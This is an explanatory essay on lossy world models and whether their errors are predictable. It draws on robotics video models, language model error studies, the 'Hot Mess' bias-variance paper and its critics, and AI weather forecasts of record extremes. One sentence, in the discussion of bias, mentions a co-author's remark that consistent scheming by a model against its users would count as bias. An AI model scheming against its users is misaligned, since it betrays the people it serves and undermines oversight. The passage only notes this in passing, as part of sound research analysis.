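# Do AI systems that rely on lossy world models make systematically predictable errors?

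## World models and what they leave out

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will change, often given an action. Weather services use world models to predict tomorrow's atmosphere from today's. Robotics groups train them on video so a controller can compare the likely results of several movements before the robot makes one. A world model that replaces a physics calculation, as in weather, fluid or molecular simulation, is also called a learned simulator or, in engineering, a surrogate.

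Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which can be run forward step by step, from implicit ones, whose predictive knowledge is part of a larger network. The distinction may matter less than it seems. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a proof that an approximate world model can be reconstructed from any sufficiently general agent, even if nobody built one in.

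### From single steps to a rollout

Suppose someone films children throwing a ball around a garden, with a cheap camera that blurs whatever moves, and wants a program that continues the film. The recording is all the training material needed. The program receives a state, which is a description of the situation at one moment (here, one frame), along with a code for any action, such as a kick. It then predicts the next state. A formula called the loss scores the difference between the prediction and the actual next state, and training repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce this score across the whole recording. In symbols, the program computes $\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ from state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and a common loss is the squared error $\|\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|^2$. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists this and a measure of distance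 between probability distributions as the usual choices.

Predicting a single frame is not much use. To look further ahead, the program repeatedly takes its own output as the next input, producing a long prediction called a rollout. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) writes this as the one-step model nested inside itself N times. Any error in one predicted frame therefore becomes part of the starting point for the next.

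How much a world model's pictures degrade over a long rollout depends on how it was trained. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of Rocket League, a video game in which cars knock a ball into goals, trained on 10,000 hours of matches between bots. When a version was trained only on clean past frames, its pictures degraded sharply once a rollout passed the four-second length of the training clips. Mixing noise into the past frames during training kept picture quality nearly flat for five minutes.

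### Four places where information goes missing

A model is lossy if it leaves out information about the true state or its dynamics that nobody can recover from the model. The garden film loses information in four places.

The data a world model learns from already leave things out. A camera that films a thrown ball at twenty pictures a second records neither the ball's spin nor the wind, so two throws that look identical on film may curve differently, and a model can't learn to tell them apart from the film alone. Weather archives have similar gaps, since each grid cell holds an average over everything inside it and a six-hour time step skips whatever happened in between. Removing small or fast scales, or some of the variables, is called coarse-graining, and researchers can do it on purpose to see how it affects a forecast. Rocket League shows the gap clearly because its engine updates the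 physics 120 times a second and holds the ball's exact position, velocity and spin. Hu and colleagues logged all of that, but trained their model on video at 20 frames a second and on the players' keypresses.

The encoder then compresses each frame into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers that the model uses to make predictions. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) compressed 64-by-64-pixel colour frames, each made up of 12,288 numbers, into 32 numbers for a driving game and 64 for the shooting game Doom. They trained the encoder to reproduce the frames without any information about the task. It kept the brick pattern on Doom's walls but lost road tiles that mattered for driving.

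Small objects seem especially likely to be lost. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a test of intuitive physics, describes a clip in which a ball is still visible but disappears from the reconstruction by the video model Cosmos. The paper speculatively attributes this to the ball's small size. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested hidden balls of different sizes. In the large version of the video encoder VideoMAE, a trace of a hidden ball 32 pixels wide lasted about 0.3 seconds. The trace of a 16-pixel ball faded sooner, and smaller balls left none.

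Some information that a world model seems to have lost is still inside it but hard to extract. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to tell possible from impossible events using the internal activity of video encoders. For the encoder V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from near chance to roughly 85–95% about a third of the way through the network, peaked in the middle layers and fell toward the output. A planner that reads only the last layer may therefore miss information about physics that is available in earlier layers.

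The training loss also affects what a model leaves out. In a 64-by-64 frame, a ball four pixels across covers about 0.3% of the picture, so a prediction with a perfect garden and no ball scores very well. Squared error also favours blurry predictions when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the ball hits a stone and will land 30 centimetres to the left or right, with equal chances. A forecast of "right" has a squared error of either 0 or 3,600, averaging 1,800. A forecast of "in the middle" is wrong every time, but its squared error is always 900. The conditional mean, which is the average of all outcomes still possible given the input, minimises expected squared error. In a video, that average is a smear where the ball will never be. *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) calls this drift to a blurry mean a long-standing pathology of models trained on pixels.

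Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, showed that a world model's pixel error can be a poor guide to its error in predicting a game's score. They ran world models of Atari games for sixty steps and compared the game score that a detector read from the generated frames with the score in the real game under the same actions. They then replaced a few generated steps with real ones. Replacing only the steps where the player scored or the game ended removed a median of 70% of the error in the predicted score, even though their pixel error was, at the median, 0.85 times that of other steps. Replacing the same number of steps, chosen for their large pixel error, removed 15%, slightly less than the 17% removed by replacing steps picked at random.

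In one of the games, Freeway, Liu and Tang also replaced a model trained on squared error with a diffusion model, which samples one possible next frame instead of averaging the possible frames. The share of scoring events that the detector could find rose from 9% to 94%. The diffusion model used the same recordings and less training, so the information missing from the first model's output was already in the recordings.

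Finally, a world model can lack information about situations outside its training regime, the range of conditions that its data cover. If every clip of the garden shows the ball in flight, the clips provide no evidence about a ball lying in the grass. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests for such gaps by training models on one set of trajectories and then measuring their errors on trajectories toward shifted goals, which combine states and actions in new ways.

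The Rocket League model has almost the same problem as the garden one. Play between bots rarely stops, so the data contains few examples of a ball at rest. In the model, a ball that nobody touches for a while tends to pick up speed and roll toward a goal. Similarly, the bots nearly always start a kickoff by boosting toward the ball, and the generated car does the same even when a human player holds back. Someone who knew the data might have predicted the direction of both errors.

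The same guess would have been wrong for the cars. Hu and colleagues report that the training data also never shows every car parked, yet parked cars in the model stay still. This is possibly because the model receives the keypresses for each car and can learn that a car isn't driven when no keys are pressed, while it receives no comparable input for the ball. Whatever the reason, a gap in the training data does not have to produce an error in a particular direction.

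### Forecasting, planning and training a policy

The simplest use of a world model is forecasting, in which the model takes the present state and predicts future ones. Testing a robot's controller inside a video model is also forecasting, since the controller is fixed and the aim is only to predict how well it will do. Mei and colleagues describe this kind of testing as a cheap alternative to trials on hardware. The other two uses involve choosing actions, and explaining them requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn by trial and error.

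Put a small robot in the garden, two steps from the ball. The state is where the robot and the ball are. The actions are to step, to pick up the ball or to wait. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, for example "step toward the ball until you reach it, then pick it up". A reward is a number that scores each moment: here −1 for each step, 10 for picking up the ball and 0 for waiting. The return is the total reward a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

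$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, fetching the ball gives −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, which beats waiting. With γ = 0.1, it gives −1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = −1, so the robot does better to wait. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that affect a decision. It is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for the 0.99 that Liu and Tang used to score their Atari rollouts. A long horizon doesn't help if the model is poor. In the analysis in *POMRL* (2022), the best planning horizon is shorter when data are scarce and lengthens as more data improve the model.

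A planner is a procedure that searches a world model for the actions with the best predicted result. One common choice is the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein first developed for estimating the probabilities of rare events. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) gives its settings in full:

1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences, with mean zero and variance one.
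2. Draw 300 sequences from it.
3. Roll each one out in the world model and compute its cost.
4. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest cost and refit the distribution to them.
5. Go back to step 2. After 15 rounds, carry out the first action of the best sequence.

The cost is often the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. In the version described in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), refitting sets the new mean to the average of the sequences kept, $\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum a$, and the new spread to their covariance. With each round, the distribution narrows around sequences with a low predicted cost. In model predictive control, the robot then observes what really happened and the planner runs again. According to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), engineers often prefer this kind of sampling to methods that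 follow the model's gradients, because it does better at navigation and at handling objects. The settings above add up to 4,500 rollouts for one decision, and the planner ranks them all by predicted cost, without using any real outcomes.

The third use is to search for a policy during training, rather than for a plan at each moment. A learning procedure tries out policies inside the model and keeps those that earn a high predicted return. Ha and Schmidhuber did this for a Doom level in which the player must dodge fireballs. They recorded 10,000 runs of random play, trained a world model on them, and evolved a policy with 1,088 parameters to survive as long as possible inside the model. In the real game, that policy survived about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 that count as solving the level.

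### Why loss of information does not settle the matter

A model of noughts and crosses can be perfect because a table can hold every position, but no model of a garden can be. This is partly because sensors and computers cost money, but there is also a reason in principle. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats a learner as a computation running inside its environment. It proves that the learner's memory and computing power constrain it, however large it is, because the environment must have more capacity than anything it contains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues informally that a complete model of the world would have to include the modeller and the model itself.

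People disagree about how much this will matter in the long run. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the "big world hypothesis", that agents in many problems stay orders of magnitude smaller than their environments, with the view that large models will more and more closely approximate whatever produces reality. Under both views, today's models leave things out.

But leaving out detail does not always do harm. Ha and Schmidhuber's driving policy averaged 906 points, above the 900 needed to solve the game, even though its encoder had dropped some of the road. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of latent frames per second, their encoder reproduced real video more sharply, but the quality of the generated video hardly changed. Some engineers discard detail deliberately. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives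 up accuracy in the background of an image to gain it in the pixels that affect the controller.

A loss of information can also harm predictions without pushing them all in one direction. If the lens in the garden film is out of focus, it blurs the ball evenly on all sides. The centre of the smudge is still the centre of the ball, so guesses based on it will scatter around the truth. A slow shutter instead stretches the ball into a streak along its path. If the ball moves at ten metres a second and the exposure lasts a twentieth of a second, the streak is half a metre long, and its centre is 25 centimetres behind the ball's position when the shutter closes. Guesses based on that centre will put the ball too far back every time, unless the model has learned to correct for the lag. A model trained on the ball's true positions would add the 25 centimetres back, but one trained only to continue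 the streaks would not.

Knowing that a model is lossy isn't enough to tell us whether someone who knows what it leaves out can predict which way it will be wrong, or whether planning will favor plans that the model wrongly rates highly. The resting ball suggests that such predictions are sometimes possible, and the parked cars suggest that it is easy to be overconfident about them. A planner uses its model to choose actions, whereas a weather forecaster has no control over the atmosphere. The cross-entropy method discards 290 of every 300 candidate plans based only on the model's predictions, so a bad plan can survive because the model overrates it, which is how what researchers call model exploitation begins.

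## When an error is systematic, and who could predict it

An out-of-focus lens makes the garden program misplace the ball by a different distance and in a different direction each time. A slow shutter makes it place the ball about 25 centimetres too far back on every throw. Statisticians separate these two kinds of error with the bias-variance decomposition, which splits squared error into a part due to consistent error (bias) and a part due to scatter (variance).

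Suppose an engineer trains the program five times on the slow-shutter film, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The five versions place the ball 20, 24, 25, 26 and 30 centimetres behind its true position. The average miss is 25, and its square, 625, is the squared bias. The mean squared distance of the guesses from their own average is 10.4, which is the variance. The two add up to the mean squared error, 635.4. Averaging the five guesses removes the variance but leaves the squared bias.

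For a guess $f$ and an outcome $y$, the general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[f]-\mathbb{E}[y])^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

The noise term is the spread of outcomes that the input leaves open. It is zero when the ball has one true position, but not when the ball hits a stone and may land 30 centimetres to the left or right. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives the expected squared error of a guess $e$ as $v + (\mu - e)^2$, where $\mu$ is the conditional mean and $v$ is the variance of the outcomes around it. In the stone example, $v$ is 900, which is the squared error of guessing "in the middle", and no one with the same input can expect a lower error.

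Whether errors average to zero also depends on which cases go into the average. The slow shutter puts a ball flying right 25 centimetres too far left, and a ball flying left 25 centimetres too far right. If half the throws go each way, the sideways error averages to zero over all throws, but not over the throws to the right. So calling an error systematic means little without saying which class of cases is being averaged.

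### Three observers

A predictable error is one whose direction or size somebody could forecast before seeing the outcome. Who that somebody is makes a large difference.

One candidate is the model itself, which has its input and whatever training stored in its weights. Another is an insider who knows what data the model learned from and which loss the training minimised. An insider who also knows the shutter speed can calculate the 25-centimetre lag without running the program. The last is a record-keeper, who has only a list of past predictions and outcomes. After a few dozen throws, the record-keeper will find the same lag without knowing its cause. If the children start throwing twice as fast, the lag grows to 50 centimetres. The insider can predict this change, but the record-keeper has to wait for new misses to detect it.

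Engineers can train a second model, called an "assessor", to estimate how likely a given AI system is to succeed at a given task. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes such models, which learn from the test results of many systems on many tasks. They predict whether a system will fail, which is easier than predicting how it will fail.

Even that success can be misleading. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined predictors of failure for coding agents, AI systems that repair software. These predictors are often scored by the chance that they rate a failed run as riskier than a successful one. A predictor can score well by identifying software issues that are hard for every agent, without detecting anything specific to a particular run. The paper recommends comparing runs on the same issue, and counting an alarm as useful only if responding to it, for example with a second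 attempt, turns a failure into a success.

A model can also be poor at detecting its own errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) compared language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, with a reference model, Qwen3-14B. When a model made its first unsupported claim, its uncertainty and its distance from the reference both jumped. The uncertainty halved within one word fragment, but the distance lingered, so uncertainty alone would have given little sign that the model was still diverging from the reference.

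### Why an ideal forecaster cannot foresee the direction of its own error

Imagine a forecaster who uses all her information perfectly and announces the conditional mean. Could she tell, from that same information, that today's forecast is probably too low? If she could, she would raise it, and the lower number would never have been the conditional mean. Writing $I$ for her information,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X - \mathbb{E}[X \mid I] \;\big|\; I\big] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid I] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid I] = 0$$

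She may still know that a large error is likely, for instance when the weather is unsettled, but she can't say in which direction.

A forecast can be ideal in this sense even if the forecaster knows little. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, call a forecast ideal relative to an information basis if it equals the true distribution of the outcome given that information. In one of their examples, the outcome is a random number μ plus noise. One forecaster sees μ and centres her forecast on it. Another sees nothing and issues the same forecast, centred on zero, every day. Both forecasts are ideal relative to what each forecaster knows. But on a day when μ is 2, the forecaster who sees it can predict that the other's forecast will be about 2 too low. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states more generally that a prediction is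 calibrated exactly when it is the conditional mean given some set of information, which may be very small.

Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, call a forecaster cross-ideal if she makes the best use of both her own information and her competitors'. In their example, the outcome always has a mean of zero, but its spread varies. One forecaster knows the spread and the other has only a rough idea of it. The better-informed forecaster can predict how large the other's misses will tend to be, but not their direction. Extra information about a model therefore doesn't necessarily reveal a bias.

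Actual world models fall short of this ideal. They can fail to use information they have, for example when a planner reads only the last layer of a network whose middle layers represent physics better. Errors also average to zero only over the mix of situations that the conditional mean describes. A model that is ideal for matches between bots could still be biased when people play, because people leave the ball alone more often. An insider who compares the two settings might notice this in advance, but the model has no data from which to predict it.

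### A worked example

Let the outcome be $X = m + e$, where $m$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster knows $m$ and nothing about $e$, so her best forecast is $m$, and her expected error given $m$ is zero.

On the days when $X$ turned out to be 3, $m$ and $e$ each contributed 1.5 on average, because they have the same distribution. So the forecast averaged 1.5 on those days, half the actual outcome, although the forecaster made no mistake. Days with a very high outcome tend to be days when $e$ was also high, and she had no way to see $e$.

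Her forecasts are also extreme too rarely. $X$ has variance 2 and exceeds 3 on 1.7% of days, or about six days a year. The forecast has variance 1 and exceeds 3 on only 0.13% of days, or about one day every two years. An insider who knows that the forecasts are conditional means can predict this shortage of extreme forecasts before any are issued. The insider still can't predict on which days the forecast will be too low, so the error is predictable only across the collection of forecasts.

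Suppose the forecaster tries to fix the shortage by adding to $m$ a random number $e'$ drawn from the distribution of $e$. Her forecasts now exceed 3 on 1.7% of days, as often as $X$ does. But $e'$ is independent of $e$, so on the days when $X$ is 3 her forecasts still average 1.5, and her mean squared error doubles from 1 to 2. Similarly, when a world model samples one possible future instead of averaging, its output looks as varied as reality, but individual samples are no closer to what will happen.

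The shortfall grows as the cut-off for "extreme" rises. Outcomes above 3 average 3.51, while the forecasts for those days average 1.75. Outcomes above 4 average 4.42, while their forecasts average 2.21. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Beyond the record*, in the context of forecasting weather records. If some outcomes fall on each side of a cut-off, those above it have a higher mean than the whole group, so an ideal mean forecast is too low for them on average. Raising the cut-off can never shrink this gap. They add that the proof assumes fixed forecast information. Real data pool many places and dates, so the measured gap may not rise steadily.

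By the definition above, this error is systematic over the class of days when $X$ exceeds 3. But nobody can pick out those days beforehand using $m$ alone, so the forecaster cannot use the pattern to improve her forecast.

### The forecaster's dilemma

People often judge forecasters by looking back at disasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official over the lack of a warning. Italy's supreme court later acquitted the scientists. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses this case and the 2008 financial crisis to introduce a statistical problem: if forecasts are judged only on extreme outcomes, a forecaster who always predicts calamity can score better than one who makes the best possible use of the evidence.

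They showed this by simulating 10,000 outcomes with a variance of 1, where only a third of the variance was predictable. They compared a perfect forecast, a forecast that was always zero, and an "extremist" forecast that added 2.5 to the perfect one.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, outcomes above 1.64 (about the top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
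| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scored by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the top 5%. Because so little of the outcome is predictable, the perfect forecast averages only $y/3$ when the outcome is $y$. When most of the outcome is predictable, the perfect forecast scores best on the extremes too. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that a forecaster who expects scrutiny only after extreme events gains by exaggerating their probability, because nobody examines the false alarms.

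Lerch and colleagues explain that grouping cases by the forecast avoids the problem. In the worked example, the outcome averages 3 on days when the forecast is 3. A record-keeper who wants to know whether a world model underrates extremes should therefore group cases by what the model predicted, because selecting the extremes that occurred will make even an ideal mean forecast appear to underrate them.

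### From lossiness to predictable error

It is tempting to think that anyone who knows what a model leaves out must know how it will go wrong. Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. A lossy model must be wrong somewhere, because it lacks information about the world.
2. The training data, the loss and the architecture determine what the model loses.
3. So someone who knows the data, the loss and the architecture can foresee the direction of the errors.

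Premise 1 holds only if the missing information matters. Ha and Schmidhuber's driving policy solved its game even though its encoder dropped some of the road. When the information does matter, the premise guarantees errors, but not that they lean in a particular direction. The forecaster in the worked example loses $e$ completely, yet her forecasts are still unbiased given $m$ because $e$ averages out.

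Errors from lost detail stop averaging out when someone puts an average into a nonlinear formula. Suppose the wind at a bridge is equally likely to be 0 or 10 metres a second, and a model correctly predicts a mean of 5. The force of wind is proportional to the square of its speed, so an engineer might square the predicted 5 and get 25, but the true average of the squares is 50. The wind forecast is unbiased, but the engineer's estimate of the average force is half the true value, an error that anyone who knows the formula could have predicted.

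Premise 2 leaves out chance. Training starts from random numbers and usually shuffles its data, so two runs with the same recipe may produce models that err in different directions. An insider who knows only the recipe can predict the errors that the runs have in common. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much error is shared among language models that rate transcripts of school lessons. It has several models rate the same transcripts with several prompts, then divides the variation in error into a part that persists across models, a part due to the choice of model or prompt, and a part specific to the transcript or the item on the rating form. Earlier work cited in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the errors of different models become more alike as the models grow, which gives some reason to expect the shared part to be large.

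Chance can also affect a model's errors after training. *Reliability Scales Inversely* describes how a language model picks one word at random from several candidates, and every later step depends on that choice. The same happens in a video model that samples its frames when the ball hits the stone. If it samples "left", the ball will be on the left for the rest of the rollout. Someone who sees only this rollout will find a steady error to the left, but in the next rollout the error may be to the right.

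Language models provide good evidence for premise 3. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because these models learn to predict the next word of internet text, they would do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed the words of a sequence with 97% accuracy when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

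Some of the individual mistakes also went in the expected direction. GPT-4 answered 30 when asked to count 29 letters, and 30 occurs far more often in text than 29. When asked to decode a message in a rare version of the cipher, it produced a fluent but unrelated English sentence about the apocalypse. These models are long out of date, but the example still shows that an insider can predict errors before running a test.

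McCoy and colleagues do not expect this method to explain everything about language models, and they left out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. With the Rocket League model, the same kind of reasoning would have been right about the resting ball but wrong about the parked cars. Someone who knows the data and the loss can guess the direction of an error, sometimes very well, but still has to check the guess. Confirming it does not guarantee that engineers can correct the error.

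### Do larger models err more systematically?

If variance shrank faster than bias as models grew, the remaining errors would become more consistent and easier to predict for someone keeping a record of them. Hägele and colleagues tested this on language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They asked each model every question at least 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes vary with no consistent pattern.

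Model size had no uniform effect on how consistent the errors were. Within the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of error due to variance fell with size, so the remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. In their online summary, they call the relationship between model intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

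A clearer effect appeared when Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on a small artificial task, imitating a procedure that moves step by step to the minimum of a function. Larger networks had both less bias and less variance, but the bias fell much faster. As size increased, the networks became good at aiming for the minimum sooner than they became good at reaching it reliably. This task is closer to a rollout than a quiz question is, since each step starts from the network's own previous output.

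The most robust finding is that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error due to variance. This held even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could explain this rather than the models, because for many questions a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one can. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

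The sharpest criticism is *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, in which the blogger RobertM argues that in most of the experiments, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For the Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell on four of the five groups of questions. The measure is also a ratio, so a model that is almost always right can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are scattered, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything scores as coherent. Someone replying for the paper's team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications for AI safety. Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, objects that the variance figure combines failures with different causes. These objections seem right, but they don't invalidate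 the measurements.

Bias also combines different kinds of error. Hägele and colleagues divide it into how far the model departs, on average, from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, has noted that consistent scheming by a model against its users would also count as bias. A high bias figure therefore shows that errors are consistent, but not where they come from.

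Hägele and colleagues also averaged 32 answers from o4-mini at a time. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, while bias didn't change. But all 32 answers came from a single trained model, so any quirk it picked up by chance during training appears in every answer and counts as bias. The engineer with the garden program, by contrast, trained five models and could see which part of the error they shared. A record-keeper who has watched o4-mini can predict an error caused by such a quirk, but an insider who knows only the model's data and loss may not be able to.

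## Weather forecasts of record-breaking events

Weather services keep their forecasts and can compare them with what happened, so weather is a good place to look for errors in a predictable direction. Researchers debated one possible example for much of 2026. Some hold that AI weather models can't forecast much beyond the most extreme weather in their training data, and so underestimate the heat, cold or wind whenever a record is broken.

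Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining old observations with a physics model. The training data usually start in 1979. A physics-based forecast solves the equations of atmospheric motion, and as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, those equations stay the same when the weather breaks a historical record.

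### Errors that grow with the record

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast. The study used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind for each calendar month in each of 244,450 land cells outside Antarctica. Any later value beyond one of these limits counted as a record. A mild January day could therefore set a heat record if it was warmer than every January day in that cell from 1979 to 2017.

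There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can produce many heat records, since it covers neighbouring cells and may last for days. Heat records made up only about one in 1,100 of that year's cases, so they hardly affect a model's average score.

Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models beat it on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate than the AI models at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest at short lead times and narrowed after about five days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018.

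The AI models' errors also had a consistent direction. Their forecasts were generally too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold, and they forecast fewer records than occurred. The errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this pattern as an implicit, soft cap on the models' predictions. The AI models tended to fail on the same events, possibly because they share training data. HRES underestimated heat and wind records too, but by much less.

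Averaging can produce the same pattern without any cap. Developers usually train models like these on squared error, so their forecasts should fall short on extreme days just as the ideal forecaster's did in the earlier worked example. If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, as they did there, the expected shortfall on a day with outcome $x$ is

$$(1-R^2)(x-\bar{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average outcome and $R^2$ is the share of the variance that the forecast captures. This shortfall grows in a straight line too. With an $R^2$ of 0.9, each extra degree adds a tenth of a degree to the error, while a hard cap at the old record would add a full degree. So the steepness of the line might help to tell the two explanations apart, but its straightness can't. Zhang and colleagues' line also pools places where forecasts are good with places where they are poor, which makes even the steepness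 hard to interpret.

HRES avoids this handicap because it is a single run of a physics model, which follows one possible future instead of averaging several. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) compares HRES with ECMWF's ensemble, a set of 50 physics runs that start from slightly different conditions. When heat records were broken in 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ensemble's average in more than 80% of cases. Averaging seems to lower forecasts of record heat even in physics models, which are not limited by training data.

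Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had fine-tuned on weather from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year, 2020. Its errors on that year's record-breaking events followed the same pattern. The model had trained on these events, so an inability to go beyond the training data does not easily explain the errors, although the fine-tuning may have been too light to matter.

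Selecting cases by their outcome can mislead, so Zhang and colleagues also compared the models on only the cases in which both HRES and the fine-tuned GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, though on a much smaller set of cases. This is better evidence that HRES was the stronger forecaster, but it also counts against a hard cap on GraphCast's forecasts, because GraphCast had forecast a value beyond the old record in all these cases.

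### Two versions of what happened

ERA5 is one estimate of past weather. Another is the HRES analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere from which each HRES forecast starts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the HRES analysis, following the usual practice of scoring each model against its own source. Van Velthoven and colleagues revisited the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against both estimates. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) for forecasts two days ahead, for records that occurred in ERA5.

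| Model | Heat, scored against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, scored against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, scored against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, scored against HRES analysis (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

Changing only the reference reverses the ranking for both heat and cold. The heat ranking also reverses among cases where HRES and an AI model both forecast a record, so Zhang and colleagues' check has the same problem. The two references often differ on whether a record occurred. On this grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020, and only 2,548 of them were also records in the HRES analysis.

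The results differ for wind, where HRES had the smallest errors on observed records under either reference. Two days ahead, the AI models forecast between 1,096 and 1,344 wind records, while ERA5 contained 2,676 and HRES forecast 4,438. Yet when HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model was closer to ERA5. An average would behave this way, since it rarely reaches extreme values but is fairly reliable when it does.

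The forecasts for longer lead times only partly fit this explanation. FuXi forecast 1,096 wind records two days ahead but just 38 ten days ahead. A drop like that is expected if growing uncertainty pulls an average toward ordinary weather, whereas a fixed cap shouldn't tighten with lead time. But Pangu-Weather forecast slightly more wind records at ten days than at two.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

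A more direct way to test for a ceiling is to take the extremes out of a model's training data and see whether it can still forecast them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model from NVIDIA. They trained it from scratch 25 times, five times on each of these versions of ERA5 for 1979 to 2015:

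- the full data;
- data without strong cyclones, made by removing every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals;
- data of the same size as the second set, but with moments removed at random and all the strong cyclones kept;
- data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, and in ERA5 the 988-hectopascal cut-off removes roughly Categories 3 to 5. Sun and colleagues tested all the versions on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hectopascals for at least 12 hours, which they treat as Category 5.

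FourCastNet forecast these storms fairly well when trained on the full or randomly thinned data, though it made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all of its forecasts began with the storm weakening. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report in their own summary of the work that the predicted pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals, while ERA5 reached 960. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than the cut-off, the model weakened it toward the range it had trained on. A few runs for other storms reached 970, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down.

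Averaging and selection cannot explain this difference. All the versions were trained the same way and tested on the same storms, so those effects should make every version underpredict. They may account for the mild underprediction by the version with full data, but the much larger shortfall appeared only when strong cyclones were missing from the training data. That version was about as good as the others on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual scores would not have revealed the shortfall.

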